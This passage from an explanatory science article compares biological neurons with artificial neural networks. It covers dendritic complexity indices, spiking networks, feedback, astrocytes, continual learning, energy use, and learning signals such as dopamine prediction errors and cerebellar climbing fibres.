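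A second version of the model first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses, as if they were on the same branch, and passes only these sums to the small network.

| Model | Adjustable numbers in a version that passes |
|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | about 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 266,000 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron | 53,000 |
| The same, with branches | 8,104 |
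| Smallest version with branches | 5,329 |

The smallest version consists of 45 branch sums, 30 hidden units and 15 memory units. It has about four adjustable numbers for each of the cell's 1,278 inputs, compared with one for a point neuron and nearly 8,000 for the convolutional network.

Much of the reduction in size comes from the recurrent network's loops, which carry a summary of past inputs forward, whereas a convolutional network has to work out the effect of the past 153 milliseconds from the raw inputs. The recurrent model applies its hidden layer again every millisecond, so counting each application as a separate layer would make it more than a hundred layers deep. The number of layers therefore depends on how the artificial network handles time, and "five to eight" is not a count of anything inside the real neuron.

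Even the small models are more complex than a point neuron. Accuracy fell substantially when Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer, and the version without branches needed about 20 memory units, far more than traditional simplified models of neurons have. The version with branches also became less accurate when its groups of inputs no longer matched the positions of the synapses on the dendrites. However, simply adding the inputs within each branch was accurate enough. The resulting model is close to the one that Poirazi, Brannon and Mel proposed in 2003, with memory added.

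### Are human neurons harder to imitate than rat neurons?

We can also keep the network fixed and measure how well it imitates different neurons, instead of looking for the smallest network that can imitate one. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues did this for simulations of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, which *PNAS* published in July 2026 under a different title.

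Each simulated neuron had one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse per micrometre of dendrite. The team adjusted the rates of the random inputs so that every neuron fired about once a second, and simulated 12,000 stretches of ten seconds for each. They then trained the same kind of network every time, a temporal convolutional network with three layers of 128 units, from three different random starts. The Functional Complexity Index (FCI) converts the network's AUC into a score that rises as the imitation gets worse:

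$$\text{FCI}=\frac{\log_{10}\big(1000\,(1-\text{AUC})\big)}{\log_{10}\big(1000\,(1-0.9)\big)}$$

The denominator is 2, so an AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0 and an AUC of 0.9 gives an index of 1. Here is the calculation for two neurons from the upper layers of the cortex.

| Step | Human neuron | Rat neuron |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.99277 | 0.99763 |
| 1000 × (1 − AUC) | 7.23 | 2.37 |
| Logarithm of this number | 0.86 | 0.37 |
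| Half the logarithm (the index) | 0.43 | 0.19 |

The second row shows how many times in 1,000 the network ranks a silent millisecond above one with a spike. The preprint gives average indices of 0.38 for the human neurons and 0.22 for the rat neurons. The 24 values in *FCI neuron TCNs*, the team's release of its trained networks, have the same averages. Because the scale is logarithmic, this difference means the network made about twice as many ranking errors on the human neurons.

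The shape of the cells and their synapses both contributed to the difference. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave every neuron rat synapses, the human neurons still scored higher on average, but by less. Their human synapses have larger currents than the rat ones and NMDA receptors that unblock more steeply, and either change alone had only a small effect. The paper cites one study that casts doubt on whether human receptors really do unblock more steeply. The total surface area of the dendrites was the best single predictor of the index, accounting for 74% of its variation. Human neurons are much larger than rodent ones, and *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports that those in layers 2 and 3 have an average of 11.6 millimetres of dendrite, compared with 5.5 in rodents.

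The preprint also reports that 23 features of a neuron's shape explain the index completely. This result is uninformative because a linear formula with 23 coefficients and a constant can generally fit any 24 numbers exactly.

### What the index measures

The index depends on both what a network can represent and what training finds. For one of the rat neurons from layer 5, three training runs from random starting weights gave indices of 0.25, 0.27 and 0.31. The neuron and the network's design were the same each time, so the differences came from training. Two of the runs failed to find weights that score 0.25, even though such weights exist. The worst score, 0.31, matches the published score of the easiest human neuron.

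The published values use the best of the three runs, which reduces the effect of bad luck, but the best possible weights might do better. Luck probably doesn't explain the gap between the species, because all 12 human neurons scored higher than all 12 rat neurons. The ranking also stayed much the same when the team tried networks with two or seven layers on some of the neurons.

A more basic problem is that some functions, such as parity, are hard to learn but easy to compute. If a neuron computed the parity of 30 inputs, the trained network would almost certainly have an AUC of about 0.5. The index would then be 1.35, far above that of any cell in the study. Pyramidal neurons are unlikely to compute parity, but the example shows that a high index doesn't always mean a large network is needed.

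The number of inputs may also account for some of the difference between the species. In these simulations, a human neuron with twice as much dendrite has twice as many synapses, and the network has to learn their effects from the same amount of data. An older index, proposed in *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, avoids this problem because it involves no training. It counts how many NMDA spikes a neuron can produce at once without the spikes affecting one another.

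The Hebrew University's press release, *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (Steigman, 2026), goes well beyond what the study measured. It states that human neurons perform more complex computations than those of "other mammals", although the study compared them only with rat neurons. It also suggests that a single neuron could do things like tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. The study measured how hard the neurons' responses to random inputs are to predict, which doesn't show whether the neurons are doing something useful.

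Networks with only three layers also passed the 2021 mark of 0.991 for all 24 neurons, including the human ones. This does not directly contradict the earlier result, because the new simulations left out the voltage-dependent channels in the dendrites, apart from the NMDA receptors, and used different test inputs. But the number of layers is clearly hard to interpret without the details of the simulation and the test.

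### Simulated cells and random inputs

All these networks imitate simulated neurons, so even a perfect copy would reproduce the simulation's mistakes. Aizenbud and colleagues left out the dendrites' calcium and sodium channels because few models of them have been checked against experiments. The simulated synapses also have fixed strengths, so the cells do not learn. Other relevant features may still be unknown. *Dendritic shaft constrictions shape synaptic integration in neurons* reports that human dendrites have many narrow points and proposes that these create more compartments for local spikes.

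Testing the networks against living neurons is difficult because no experiment can control thousands of synapses on one cell while recording its output. Researchers can instead inject a current into a neuron, and *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) describes networks that predict how human inhibitory neurons respond. The networks learned from simulations, but their spike shapes agreed with recordings from real cells. But an injected current is a single signal, so this test largely bypasses how dendrites combine inputs.

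Random inputs could make the required network look either too large or too small. If the inputs in a living brain follow regular patterns, a network needs to be accurate only for those patterns and could be simpler. But real inputs may also be clustered or synchronised in ways that rarely happen by chance, and such inputs produce local spikes. Beniaguev and his co-authors tested their seven-layer network on inputs like these without retraining it, and it still predicted the simulated neuron well. Deeper networks did better on them than shallower ones.

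### From one neuron to a brain

If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons needed 900 artificial units, a copy of the brain would need about 77 trillion units. This is probably a large overestimate, since most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with only a few short dendrites, and later models are much more compact. If about four adjustable numbers per input were enough for every cell, dendrites would make the network a few times larger than one built from point neurons. In either case, the network's size grows in proportion to the number of neurons, so including dendrites does not cause the exponential growth needed to approximate arbitrary functions.

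Copying neurons one at a time does not guarantee a good copy of a circuit, though. Suppose a copied neuron wrongly fires in 0.2% of silent milliseconds, the false-alarm rate chosen for the integrate-and-fire example in the 2021 study. That is about two false spikes a second, when the real neuron may fire only once a second. Each extra spike in the cortex sets off others, so a circuit of such copies would soon stop following the original's exact activity. Finding out whether its activity kept the same statistics would require a separate test.

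A network may also be able to do the brain's tasks without copying its dendrites. In *Going deeper with morphologically detailed neural networks by simulation-based gradient propagation*, He, Du and Huang (2026) built image-recognition networks out of simulated neurons with realistic dendritic trees and compared them with ordinary networks of the same design. Both kinds were 98.4% accurate on handwritten digits. On small colour photographs, the detailed network was 52.6% accurate and the ordinary one 53.0%. When the researchers altered the images to mislead the networks, the detailed ones did better by about 5 percentage points on digits and 4 on photographs at the strongest setting they reported.

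The equal accuracy is not surprising, because these dendrites were passive and the images arrived as steady trains of spikes. The researchers' equations show that each simulated neuron then computes nearly the same weighted sum as a point neuron. The experiment therefore hardly tests the effect of the NMDA receptors that made the layer 5 neuron so hard to imitate, or the possibility that dendrites help the brain learn by carrying error signals.

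## Which other features of brains do artificial networks leave out, and do they matter?

Besides dendrites, standard artificial networks lack spikes, most feedback connections, separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, chemical modulators, glial cells and synapses that keep changing. Leaving out a feature could limit what a network can represent or learn, or just make the network take more resources to build and run.

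For representation, Funahashi and Nakamura's theorem already implies that some network can imitate a brain with all these features for a finite time, although sharp spike thresholds remain a difficulty.

Researchers disagree about how much the missing features matter for learning and energy use. On one view, they are details of how biology computes, and a larger network can make up for their absence. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, calls it remarkable that networks have imitated several aspects of human cognition without inhibitory interneurons or glial cells. On the other view, these features make the brain's learning fast and energy-efficient. Fitch (2023), in *Cellular computation and cognition*, argues that learning within single dendrites saves energy because the whole cell does not have to fire.

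### Spikes and their timing

An artificial unit's output stands for a firing rate, but measuring a rate may take too long for some of what brains do. Maass (1997), in *Networks of Spiking Neurons*, notes that people can classify a picture in about 100 milliseconds, even though the signal passes through at least ten stages of neurons. That leaves about 10 milliseconds per stage, and a neuron that fires fewer than 100 times a second usually fires at most once in that time. One spike is too few to measure a single neuron's rate, though a group of neurons could still signal a rate by how many of them fire together.

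Maass proved that computing with spike times can require far fewer units. Suppose each input neuron represents a number by when it fires, and the task is to detect whether any two numbers are equal. The spikes for 2, 5 and 9 arrive separately, but with 2, 5 and 5, two spikes arrive together and push the receiving neuron over its threshold. One spiking neuron can do this for any number of inputs, provided that unequal numbers are far enough apart. A feedforward sigmoid network needs at least $(n-4)/2-1$ hidden units for $n$ numbers, or 4,997 for 10,000. Two spikes rarely fire a real neuron, so Maass also analysed a version that requires two groups of three matching inputs. With 10,000 synapses, the sigmoid network then needs at least 1,663 hidden units.

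The saving in units comes from processing the spikes over time, which artificial networks can also do. If an artificial threshold unit receives the spikes millisecond by millisecond, it can detect a match by checking whether at least two inputs are active in the same millisecond. The feedforward network needs so many units because it receives the firing times as a list of numbers and has to compare them.

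Spikes can also limit what a network can compute. In Maass's simplest model, where each spike has a constant effect on the receiving cell for a fixed time, no network, however large, can test whether $x_1+x_2=x_3$ for inputs represented by firing times, although three ordinary threshold units can. The limitation disappears if the effect of a spike rises and falls gradually, as it does in real neurons. Maass showed in *Fast sigmoidal networks via spiking neurons* (1997) that networks of noisy spiking neurons are also universal approximators.

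*On the Universal Representation Property of Spiking Neural Networks* (Hundrieser, Tuchel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for whole spike trains. The feedforward spiking networks it studies can exactly represent any rule that determines the output spikes from a limited stretch of past input. If the rule depends on the last $m$ spikes of one input, about $\sqrt{m}$ neurons are enough. With several inputs, the number of neurons needed in the worst case grows exponentially with both $m$ and the number of inputs, unless the rule breaks down into simpler parts. Spiking networks therefore face the same curse of dimensionality as ordinary ones. The paper also shows how to rewrite these networks as recurrent artificial networks.

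Spikes make training harder because a tiny change in a threshold's input almost never changes its output. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, which gives gradient descent no direction for adjusting the weights. Engineers get round this with surrogate gradients. The network still produces spikes, but training calculates the slopes as if the threshold were a smooth curve. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), spiking networks that work at large scale still depend on surrogate gradients.

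The best current measurement of how much spikes worsen a language model's predictions comes from *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (Saunders, Ren and He, 2026), which compared spiking and non-spiking versions of the same design, trained with equal amounts of computation. With the least computation tested, the spiking version's loss was 0.34 higher, meaning it typically gave the correct next piece of text 29% less probability. With the most, about 33 times as much, the difference was 0.23, or 20% less probability. Interpolation between these results suggests that the non-spiking version could match the best spiking one with about a quarter of the computation.

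The penalty for using spikes shrank as the networks grew, which favours the view that biological details matter less at larger scales. But Saunders and colleagues worked far below the scale of leading models, and they do not know whether the trend continues. Their networks also learned by surrogate gradients, so the result does not show how well spikes work with the brain's own way of learning.

### Feedback in the visual system

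The visual cortex has dense connections within each area and from later areas back to earlier ones, which feedforward image-recognition networks lack. In 2019 neuroscientists at MIT tested whether these loops matter for recognising an object at a glance. They showed 1,320 pictures to people, monkeys and AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward network. The monkeys did much better than AlexNet on 266 pictures and about equally well on 149.

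The team then recorded from 424 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last main stage of the monkeys' visual pathway. For each picture, they measured how long it took until the object could be identified from the recorded activity as accurately as the monkey identified it. This took a median of 115 milliseconds for the pictures AlexNet could identify and 145 for the difficult ones. Responses began at the same time for both, so the difficult pictures seemed to need extra processing after the signal arrived.

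AlexNet's activity explained about 44% of the predictable variation in the neurons' responses between 90 and 110 milliseconds, but less than 20% in the later responses. Networks with more than 20 layers explained more of the variation in the later responses, as did a four-layer network with loops.

The MIT results suggest that loops mainly affect the resources a network needs. Running a four-layer recurrent network for five steps is like running a 20-layer feedforward network that uses the same weights five times. Extra layers can therefore replace loops for a fixed length of time, but this requires more units and usually more weights. The brain seems to reuse its circuits and spend about 30 milliseconds longer on a difficult picture. However, the experiment did not switch off any feedback connections, so the evidence that loops caused the delay is indirect.

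Language models also have a feedback loop, because each word they produce becomes part of their next input. But in a standard transformer, a late layer cannot send its activity directly back to an earlier one, so the word itself is the only information that returns from the output to the input.

### Excitatory and inhibitory cells

An artificial unit can have positive connections to some units and negative ones to others, whereas a cortical neuron generally either excites all its targets or inhibits them all, a rule neuroscientists call Dale's principle.

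The rule that a neuron's outgoing connections are either all excitatory or all inhibitory makes little difference to what a network can represent. Suppose an artificial unit has outgoing weights of +2 and −1. We can replace it with two copies that receive the same inputs, an excitatory one that sends the +2 and an inhibitory one that sends the −1. Hundrieser and colleagues note that, for their networks, this replacement at most doubles the number of neurons.

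Dale's principle complicates the Hopfield network, a model of memory in which a recurrent network stores memories as stable patterns of activity. The classic proof that the network's activity settles down requires the connection from neuron A to neuron B to equal the one from B to A. If A is excitatory and B is inhibitory, the connection from A is positive and the one from B is negative, so they can't be equal. Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* that the quantity the proof relies on may then not exist, though other conditions can still guarantee that the network settles.

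Etter reports that networks that obey the rule can still learn as efficiently as ordinary ones if inhibition centres and rescales the excitatory signals. Many artificial networks already have normalisation layers that do something similar. But they lack the brain's variety of inhibitory cells, which have hundreds of subtypes. Some act on the cell body and control whether a neuron fires, while others act on the dendrites and can control whether its synapses change.

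### Neuromodulators

Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as norepinephrine and acetylcholine, that change how whole circuits respond. They can, for example, multiply a neuron's total input $z$ by a factor $m$, so that a sigmoid unit's output becomes $\sigma(mz)$. When $z$ is 1, the output is 0.57 if $m$ is 0.3 and 0.95 if $m$ is 3. A single chemical signal can make thousands of neurons respond more sharply without changing any synapse.

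An artificial network can represent this by taking $m$ as another input. The nearest counterparts to neuromodulation are the gates in an LSTM, which let one signal multiply another, and the prompt of a language model, which lets the same weights do different tasks. Gates and prompts change only the network's activity, whereas neuromodulators also influence when synapses can change.

Etter describes a circuit that may limit learning to important moments. Normally, one type of inhibitory cell blocks the signals in an excitatory neuron's dendrites that lead to learning. When something important happens, neuromodulators activate a second type of inhibitory cell, which silences the first and lifts the block. Ordinary training of artificial networks has no close equivalent, since it usually adjusts the weights after every batch of examples, important or not. If the circuit works as Etter describes,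 it supports the view that biological details help brains learn efficiently, but confirming this would require directly comparing learning with and without the circuit.

### Glial cells

About half the cells in the human brain are glia rather than neurons. The glial cells called astrocytes have fine branches that wrap around synapses, and a single astrocyte can contact more than a million synapses.

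Some effects that neuroscientists had credited to neurons depend on astrocytes. Lefton and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine signals through astrocytes to modulate synapses*, found that norepinephrine no longer affected the synapses they studied once they removed its receptors from astrocytes alone. Astrocytes can also change behaviour. The Transmitter's *Astrocytes sense neuromodulators to orchestrate neuronal activity and shape behavior* describes experiments in which zebrafish larvae swim in a virtual world without seeming to move forward. Norepinephrine rises and acts through astrocyte-like cells to turn on inhibitory neurons, and the fish stop swimming. A model of the neurons alone would leave out this pathway.

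Artificial networks may not need artificial astrocytes. *Multi-timescale Computation by Astrocytes* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that astrocytes in the mouse cerebellum turn norepinephrine into separate fast signals, which affect learning from rewards, and slow signals, which maintain behavioural states. An artificial network that the researchers trained on a similar task developed the same kind of fast and slow activity without being designed to.

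Astrocytes might also store memories. In a model by Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2023), in *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory*, the activity at one synapse changes the calcium level in the astrocyte branch around it. The calcium signal spreads to other branches and adjusts the synapses there. The strength of the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$ then depends on the activity $\phi$ of all the other pairs of neurons:

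$$g_{ij}=\sum_{k,l}T_{ijkl}\,\phi_k\phi_l$$

Here $T_{ijkl}$ describes how strongly the branch at the synapse between $k$ and $l$ influences the branch at the synapse between $i$ and $j$. A model with $N$ neurons has about $N^2$ synapses and $N^2$ astrocyte branches. It can store on the order of $N^3$ patterns, or about $N$ for each neuron, synapse or branch. In earlier biological models, the number of stored patterns grew only in proportion to $N$.

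The advantage is smaller if we count adjustable numbers instead of cells and synapses. With 100 neurons, the model stores about a million patterns of 100 bits each, or 100 million bits, ignoring constant factors. But $T$ also has 100⁴, or 100 million, entries, so each adjustable number stores a roughly constant amount of information, as it does in a Hopfield network. It also seems unlikely that a real astrocyte can tune the influence between every pair of its branches separately, because calcium spreads.

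Engineers already use the closest artificial equivalent to astrocytes. Kozachkov and colleagues show that their model is a form of dense associative memory, a family of networks related to the attention operation in transformers. The similarity is mathematical and doesn't include astrocytes' slow responses, which take from a few hundred milliseconds to minutes.

### Synapses that keep changing

Most artificial networks learn during training and then keep their weights fixed while people use them, whereas a brain's synapses change throughout life. As noted earlier, a recurrent network with fixed weights can still represent a system that learns, but training a network on one thing after another is difficult.

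Suppose a network computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights equal to 1. We now train it to output 0 for (1, 0).

1. The second input is zero, so gradient descent changes only $w_1$, which falls from 1 to 0.
2. The network now gives the right answer for (1, 0).
3. For (1, 1) it outputs 1 instead of 2, so it has lost what it learned first.

Weights of 0 and 2 would give both answers, and gradient descent finds them if it trains on both examples together. So the network can represent the solution but does not learn it when the examples arrive one after the other, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. A larger network may have more room to keep tasks apart, but plain gradient descent does not protect the old answers.

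Etter reports that standard deep learning still struggles to build up knowledge step by step. The usual remedy is to store old examples and train on them again alongside new ones. Other researchers are borrowing ideas from biology. *Astrocyte-gated multi-timescale plasticity for online continual learning in deep spiking neural networks* describes a rule in which a slow signal modelled on astrocytes controls how much recent activity can change the weights.

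The nearest counterpart in today's language models is learning from the prompt. If a user defines a made-up word, the model can use it correctly straight away, with no change to its weights. But the model can no longer use the word correctly once the definition is gone from its input, unless another system stores the text and supplies it again. A person who hears a new word a few times may still know it years later.

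Continual learning is therefore the clearest case in which a feature of brains affects learning, and scale has not solved the problem. It is less clear whether constant change in the synapses solves it. Fitch argues that synapses change too much to be the only place where brains keep long-term memories, because even the longest-lasting changes in the shape of dendritic spines probably last only a few months, while some memories last a lifetime. Brains also have to protect old knowledge from new learning, and neuroscientists do not fully understand how they do it.

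### Energy

Brains learn on very little power. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses roughly 3,200 kilowatt-hours in its first 18 years. A cluster of 1,000 AI chips drawing 700 watts each would use that much in about four and a half hours, and training a leading model takes many more chips running for far longer. The comparison is not entirely fair, because evolution had already shaped the brain before birth, and because millions of people can use copies of a model after one training run.

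Spikes are a common explanation for the brain's low energy use. A silent neuron sends nothing, and processing a spike takes only an addition where an ordinary network needs a multiplication. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) describes a spiking model with the same average test score as LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from 2023. It reports an energy use of 4.14 joules for the spiking model, compared with 31.77 for LLaMA-2-7B and 8.94 for versions that store their numbers with 6 bits. These figures are close to the number of operations multiplied by a fixed energy per operation, so they seem to leave out the energy needed to fetch data from memory.

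Spiking networks can lose their energy advantage when the calculation includes memory access. In *STEP* (2025), which included it, a spiking transformer used more energy than an ordinary one with low-precision numbers. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) explains why. In five time steps, a neuron can fire between zero and five times, which gives six possible values. An ordinary unit can send any of these values at once as a 3-bit number. The ordinary network fetches each weight from memory at most once, while the spiking network fetches it again for every spike. Yan, Bai and colleagues calculate that, on typical brain-inspired hardware, the spiking network saves energy only if neurons fire in fewer than 5.7% of time steps.

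Saunders and colleagues trained language models in which up to about 36% of the neurons fired at each step. A cortical neuron that fires once a second is active in only 0.1% of milliseconds. Most of the saving may therefore come from how rarely neurons fire, and neurons in current spiking language models fire far more often than those in the brain.

Hardware also affects how much energy a network uses. Loihi 2, a research chip from Intel, keeps memory next to its artificial neurons, so data do not have to travel far. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) reports that the chip simulated a small worm's nervous system with less than 0.05% of the energy that standard simulation software used on a conventional computer. Most of the saving came from finishing about 1,200 times sooner. *All On-Board* (2026) reports that a Loihi 2 chip learned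 to balance a pole on a moving cart with less than a thousandth of the energy an ordinary processor used.

These are the strongest results for the view that brain-like features make learning take less energy, but both tasks are tiny and suit the chip well. The largest artificial networks run on chips designed for dense multiplication, and Al Mubasher and Awad argue that this hardware suits backpropagation better than learning rules that change a few connections at a time. Computer models of the brain may therefore seem inefficient partly because they run on unsuitable machines. Making an artificial network larger does not make up for the difference in energy, since each added unit increases the power it needs on the same hardware.

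## What teaches a brain, if nobody labels the right answers?

Brains rarely get labels, but they get other teaching signals all the time, such as rewards, pain and failed predictions. A teaching signal is anything that shows a network or a neuron how to change. A label is one kind, a right answer that somebody attaches to an example, such as the word "cat" on a photograph. People often argue that artificial networks cannot learn as brains do because networks need a supervision signal and brains have none, but this argument treats labels as the only kind of teaching signal.

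Artificial networks can also learn without labels. Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text, which is called self-supervised learning because the text itself supplies the answer. If the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.2 after "the cat sat on the", and "mat" does come next, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. A probability of 0.5 would have given a loss of about 0.7. People wrote the text, and developers later train the model on example answers and human ratings, but nobody has to label the billions of pages used in the first stage.

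Teaching signals differ in how much information they carry. If a task has 1,000 possible responses and only one is right, a label identifies it immediately. A learner that finds out only whether its last response was right needs about 500 attempts on average.

| Signal | What it conveys | Artificial example | Candidate in the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label or output error | The right output, or how far off the output was | Image classification | Climbing fibres in the cerebellum |
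| Prediction error | How the next input differed from the expected one | Training on text | Responses to unexpected sensations in the cortex |
| Reward | How good the outcome was | Game-playing programs | Dopamine |
| No error signal | Which cells were active together | Hopfield networks | Hebbian changes at many synapses |

### Predicting the senses

A brain could learn by predicting what it will see next, much as a language model learns by predicting the next word in a text, because the right answer arrives a moment later. In 2012 Georg Keller, Tobias Bonhoeffer and Mark Hübener let mice run through a virtual tunnel whose walls moved past at the mouse's own speed. When the researchers briefly froze the picture, some neurons in the visual cortex fired strongly. These neurons responded much less when a mouse watched a recording that stopped in the same way, so they seemed to be comparing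 the scene with what the mouse would expect to see from its own movements.

*Unsigned temporal difference errors in cortical L5 dendrites during learning*, by Schoenfeld, Kollmorgen and colleagues, gives some evidence that the cortex learns from such responses, which their existence alone does not show. Mice learned to tell coarse sandpaper from smooth with their whiskers, and got water for licking at the right one. Early in training, some dendrites in the touch area of the cortex responded to the unexpected water. This response faded as the mice improved, while other dendrites responded more and more to the touch that predicted the water. When the researchers inhibited the dendrites at the moment of the outcome, untrained mice did not learn the task.

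These signals were unsigned, so they marked an outcome as surprising without distinguishing better from worse. Such a signal can indicate when to learn, but not whether a given neuron should fire more or less. The signals also concerned reward as much as sensation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the cortex learns from purely sensory errors.

### Dopamine as an error in predicted reward

The evidence is stronger for reward. Dopamine is a chemical that certain neurons deep in the brain release over wide areas, including the striatum, which helps select actions. When a monkey receives a drop of juice it did not expect, most of these neurons fire a short burst. If a light reliably comes on before the juice, then after several days of training the neurons fire the burst after the light and no longer respond to the juice. If the juice fails to arrive, the neurons fire below their normal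 rate at the moment it was due.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, explained this pattern with temporal-difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had introduced in the early 1980s. The learner keeps an estimate $\hat V(t)$ of the reward still to come at each step of a trial, and computes an error from successive estimates:

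$$\delta(t)=r(t)+\gamma\,\hat V(t+1)-\hat V(t)$$

Here $r(t)$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. After each trial, every estimate moves by a fraction $\alpha$ of its error. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, $\alpha$ is 0.5, a light comes on at step 1, and juice arrives at step 3 as a reward of 1.

1. On the first trial all the estimates are zero. The juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the estimate for step 3 rises to 0.5.
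2. On the second trial the juice produces an error of only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. There is also an error just before it, at step 2, of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. The estimate for step 2 therefore starts to rise as well.
3. After many trials the estimates for steps 1, 2 and 3 settle at 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The juice now produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The light produces one of 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0, or about 0.73, because nothing predicted the light.
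4. If the juice fails to arrive on a later trial, the error at step 3 is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

The errors match the burst at the first juice, its move to the light, and the dip when the juice is missing. The formula also explains what psychologists call blocking. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and a sound then always accompanies the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound. The food arrives as predicted, so there is no error to learn from.

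Much of this evidence is correlational. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for the circuit that does the subtraction. They gave mice a smell followed by a pulse of light that released dopamine in the striatum, in place of a real reward. Certain striatal neurons gradually came to respond more to the smell, as expected if they encode an estimate of value. The team then stimulated neurons of this type in untrained mice. The dopamine neurons first fired more and then less, so their response was roughly the present input minus the input shortly before. The circuit could therefore compute the difference between the two estimates in the formula without any training.

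The responses that developed in the first part of the experiment were only about 5% as large as the response to an unexpected drop of water. The neuroscientist Kauê Costa thinks the case would be stronger if the artificial signal also changed the mice's choices (Mesa, 2026, *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*).

A more serious difficulty is how fast animals learn. Standard temporal-difference models treat $\alpha$ as a fixed number, so more pairings of cue and reward should produce more learning. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave thirsty mice a tone followed by sugar water, then waited either one minute or ten minutes before the next tone. Mice with the one-minute gap needed an average of 94 pairings before they began to lick at the tone, while those with the ten-minute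 gap needed only 8.8. Both groups took about an hour and a half of training, so the extra pairings did not speed up learning. The dopamine response to the tone also developed in about a tenth as many pairings with the longer gap.

We could fix the formula by making $\alpha$ proportional to the time between rewards, but the theory gives no reason to do so. Burke and colleagues prefer a model in which learning works backwards. When a reward arrives, the brain updates its record of which events tend to come before rewards, and dopamine signals that an event is worth tracing back to its cause. Vijay Namboodiri, who led that work, told Mesa that Campbell and colleagues' circuit does not rule out his model. The two camps also disagree about what happens when animals receive extra rewards without a cue. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that an experiment that seemed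 to favour prediction errors did not account for animals generalising from one cue to another.

Dopamine is a teaching signal in both models, but they differ on what it computes. Either way, the signal is very coarse. In an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the neuroscientist Mark Harnett calls learning from such broadcasts inefficient because all the neurons get the same one. But in a 2026 experiment on mice, his team found that the cortex also has signals specific to individual neurons.

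### An error line in the cerebellum

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has the clearest example of a dedicated error signal. Its output neurons, the Purkinje cells, each receive two kinds of input. In humans, about a million synapses from thin parallel fibres carry information about what the body is doing and sensing. The other input usually comes from a single climbing fibre, which fires at most a few times a second but wraps around the cell's dendrites and sets off a large, distinctive response.

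In *A theory of cerebellar cortex*, Marr (1969) proposed that the cerebellum learns motor skills through this arrangement, with the climbing fibre controlling changes in the parallel-fibre synapses. He thought the synapses grew stronger. In *A Theory of Cerebellar Function*, Albus (1971) compared the circuit to a perceptron and argued that learning would be stable only if it mainly weakened the synapses. Masao Ito, who had proposed his own version in 1970, showed experimentally in the 1980s that the synapses do weaken when the climbing and parallel fibres are active together.

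Weakening a synapse can improve a movement because Purkinje cells inhibit the cells that receive their output. If a Purkinje cell fires less, the movement gets stronger. Kawato, Ohmae and colleagues (2020), in *50 years since the Marr, Ito, and Albus models of the cerebellum*, show that the rule can amount to gradient descent. Let $e$ be the difference between the output the movement needs and the one it gets, and suppose the climbing fibre fires above its normal rate in proportion to $e$. If $x_i$ is the activity of parallel fibre $i$, then gradient descent on the squared error changes its synapse by

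$$\Delta w_i=-2\varepsilon\,e\,x_i$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the step size. With $e$ at 0.4 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.25, a synapse whose fibre is active ($x_i=1$) weakens by 0.2, and one whose fibre is silent does not change. If only one fibre was active, the Purkinje cell now fires 0.2 less and the error has halved.

Silva, Ramírez-Buriticá and colleagues (2024), in *Climbing fibers provide essential instructive signals for associative learning*, tested the theory on a simple reflex. If a light regularly comes on just before a puff of air hits a mouse's eye, the mouse learns to close the eye when it sees the light. When the team replaced the puff with laser stimulation of the climbing fibres, the mice still learned, even though the laser did not make them blink. When the laser came later, they changed the timing of the blink. With a real puff of air, silencing the climbing fibres at the right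 moment blocked learning completely, and so did slightly reducing their effect on Purkinje cells. Stimulating Purkinje cells directly could also teach the reflex, so climbing fibres are necessary for learning from a natural stimulus but are not the only possible trigger.

This is supervised learning in the engineer's sense, because an error signal corrects a specific output. The puff of air serves as the label that a person would otherwise provide.

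It is less clear whether the rest of the cerebellum works this way. *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?* (Diedrichsen and McDougle, 2026) reports that when animals learn from rewards, climbing fibres often signal a surprising outcome without distinguishing good surprises from bad ones. Gradient descent needs that distinction. A climbing fibre also can't easily signal negative errors, because it normally fires about once a second and has to stay silent for a second or more before the change is noticeable. Kawato and colleagues now think that the evolutionarily newer parts of the cerebellum take part in learning from rewards.

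### Learning without an error signal

Some synapses change without any measure of error. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection grows stronger when the sending cell helps to fire the receiving cell. The simplest version is $\Delta w=\eta\,x\,y$, where $\Delta w$ is the change in the connection's strength, $x$ is the input, $y$ is the neuron's output and $\eta$ is the step size. Timing also matters. In 1998 Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo reported that synapses between cultured neurons from the rat hippocampus strengthened if the input arrived up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving cell fired, and weakened if it arrived just after.

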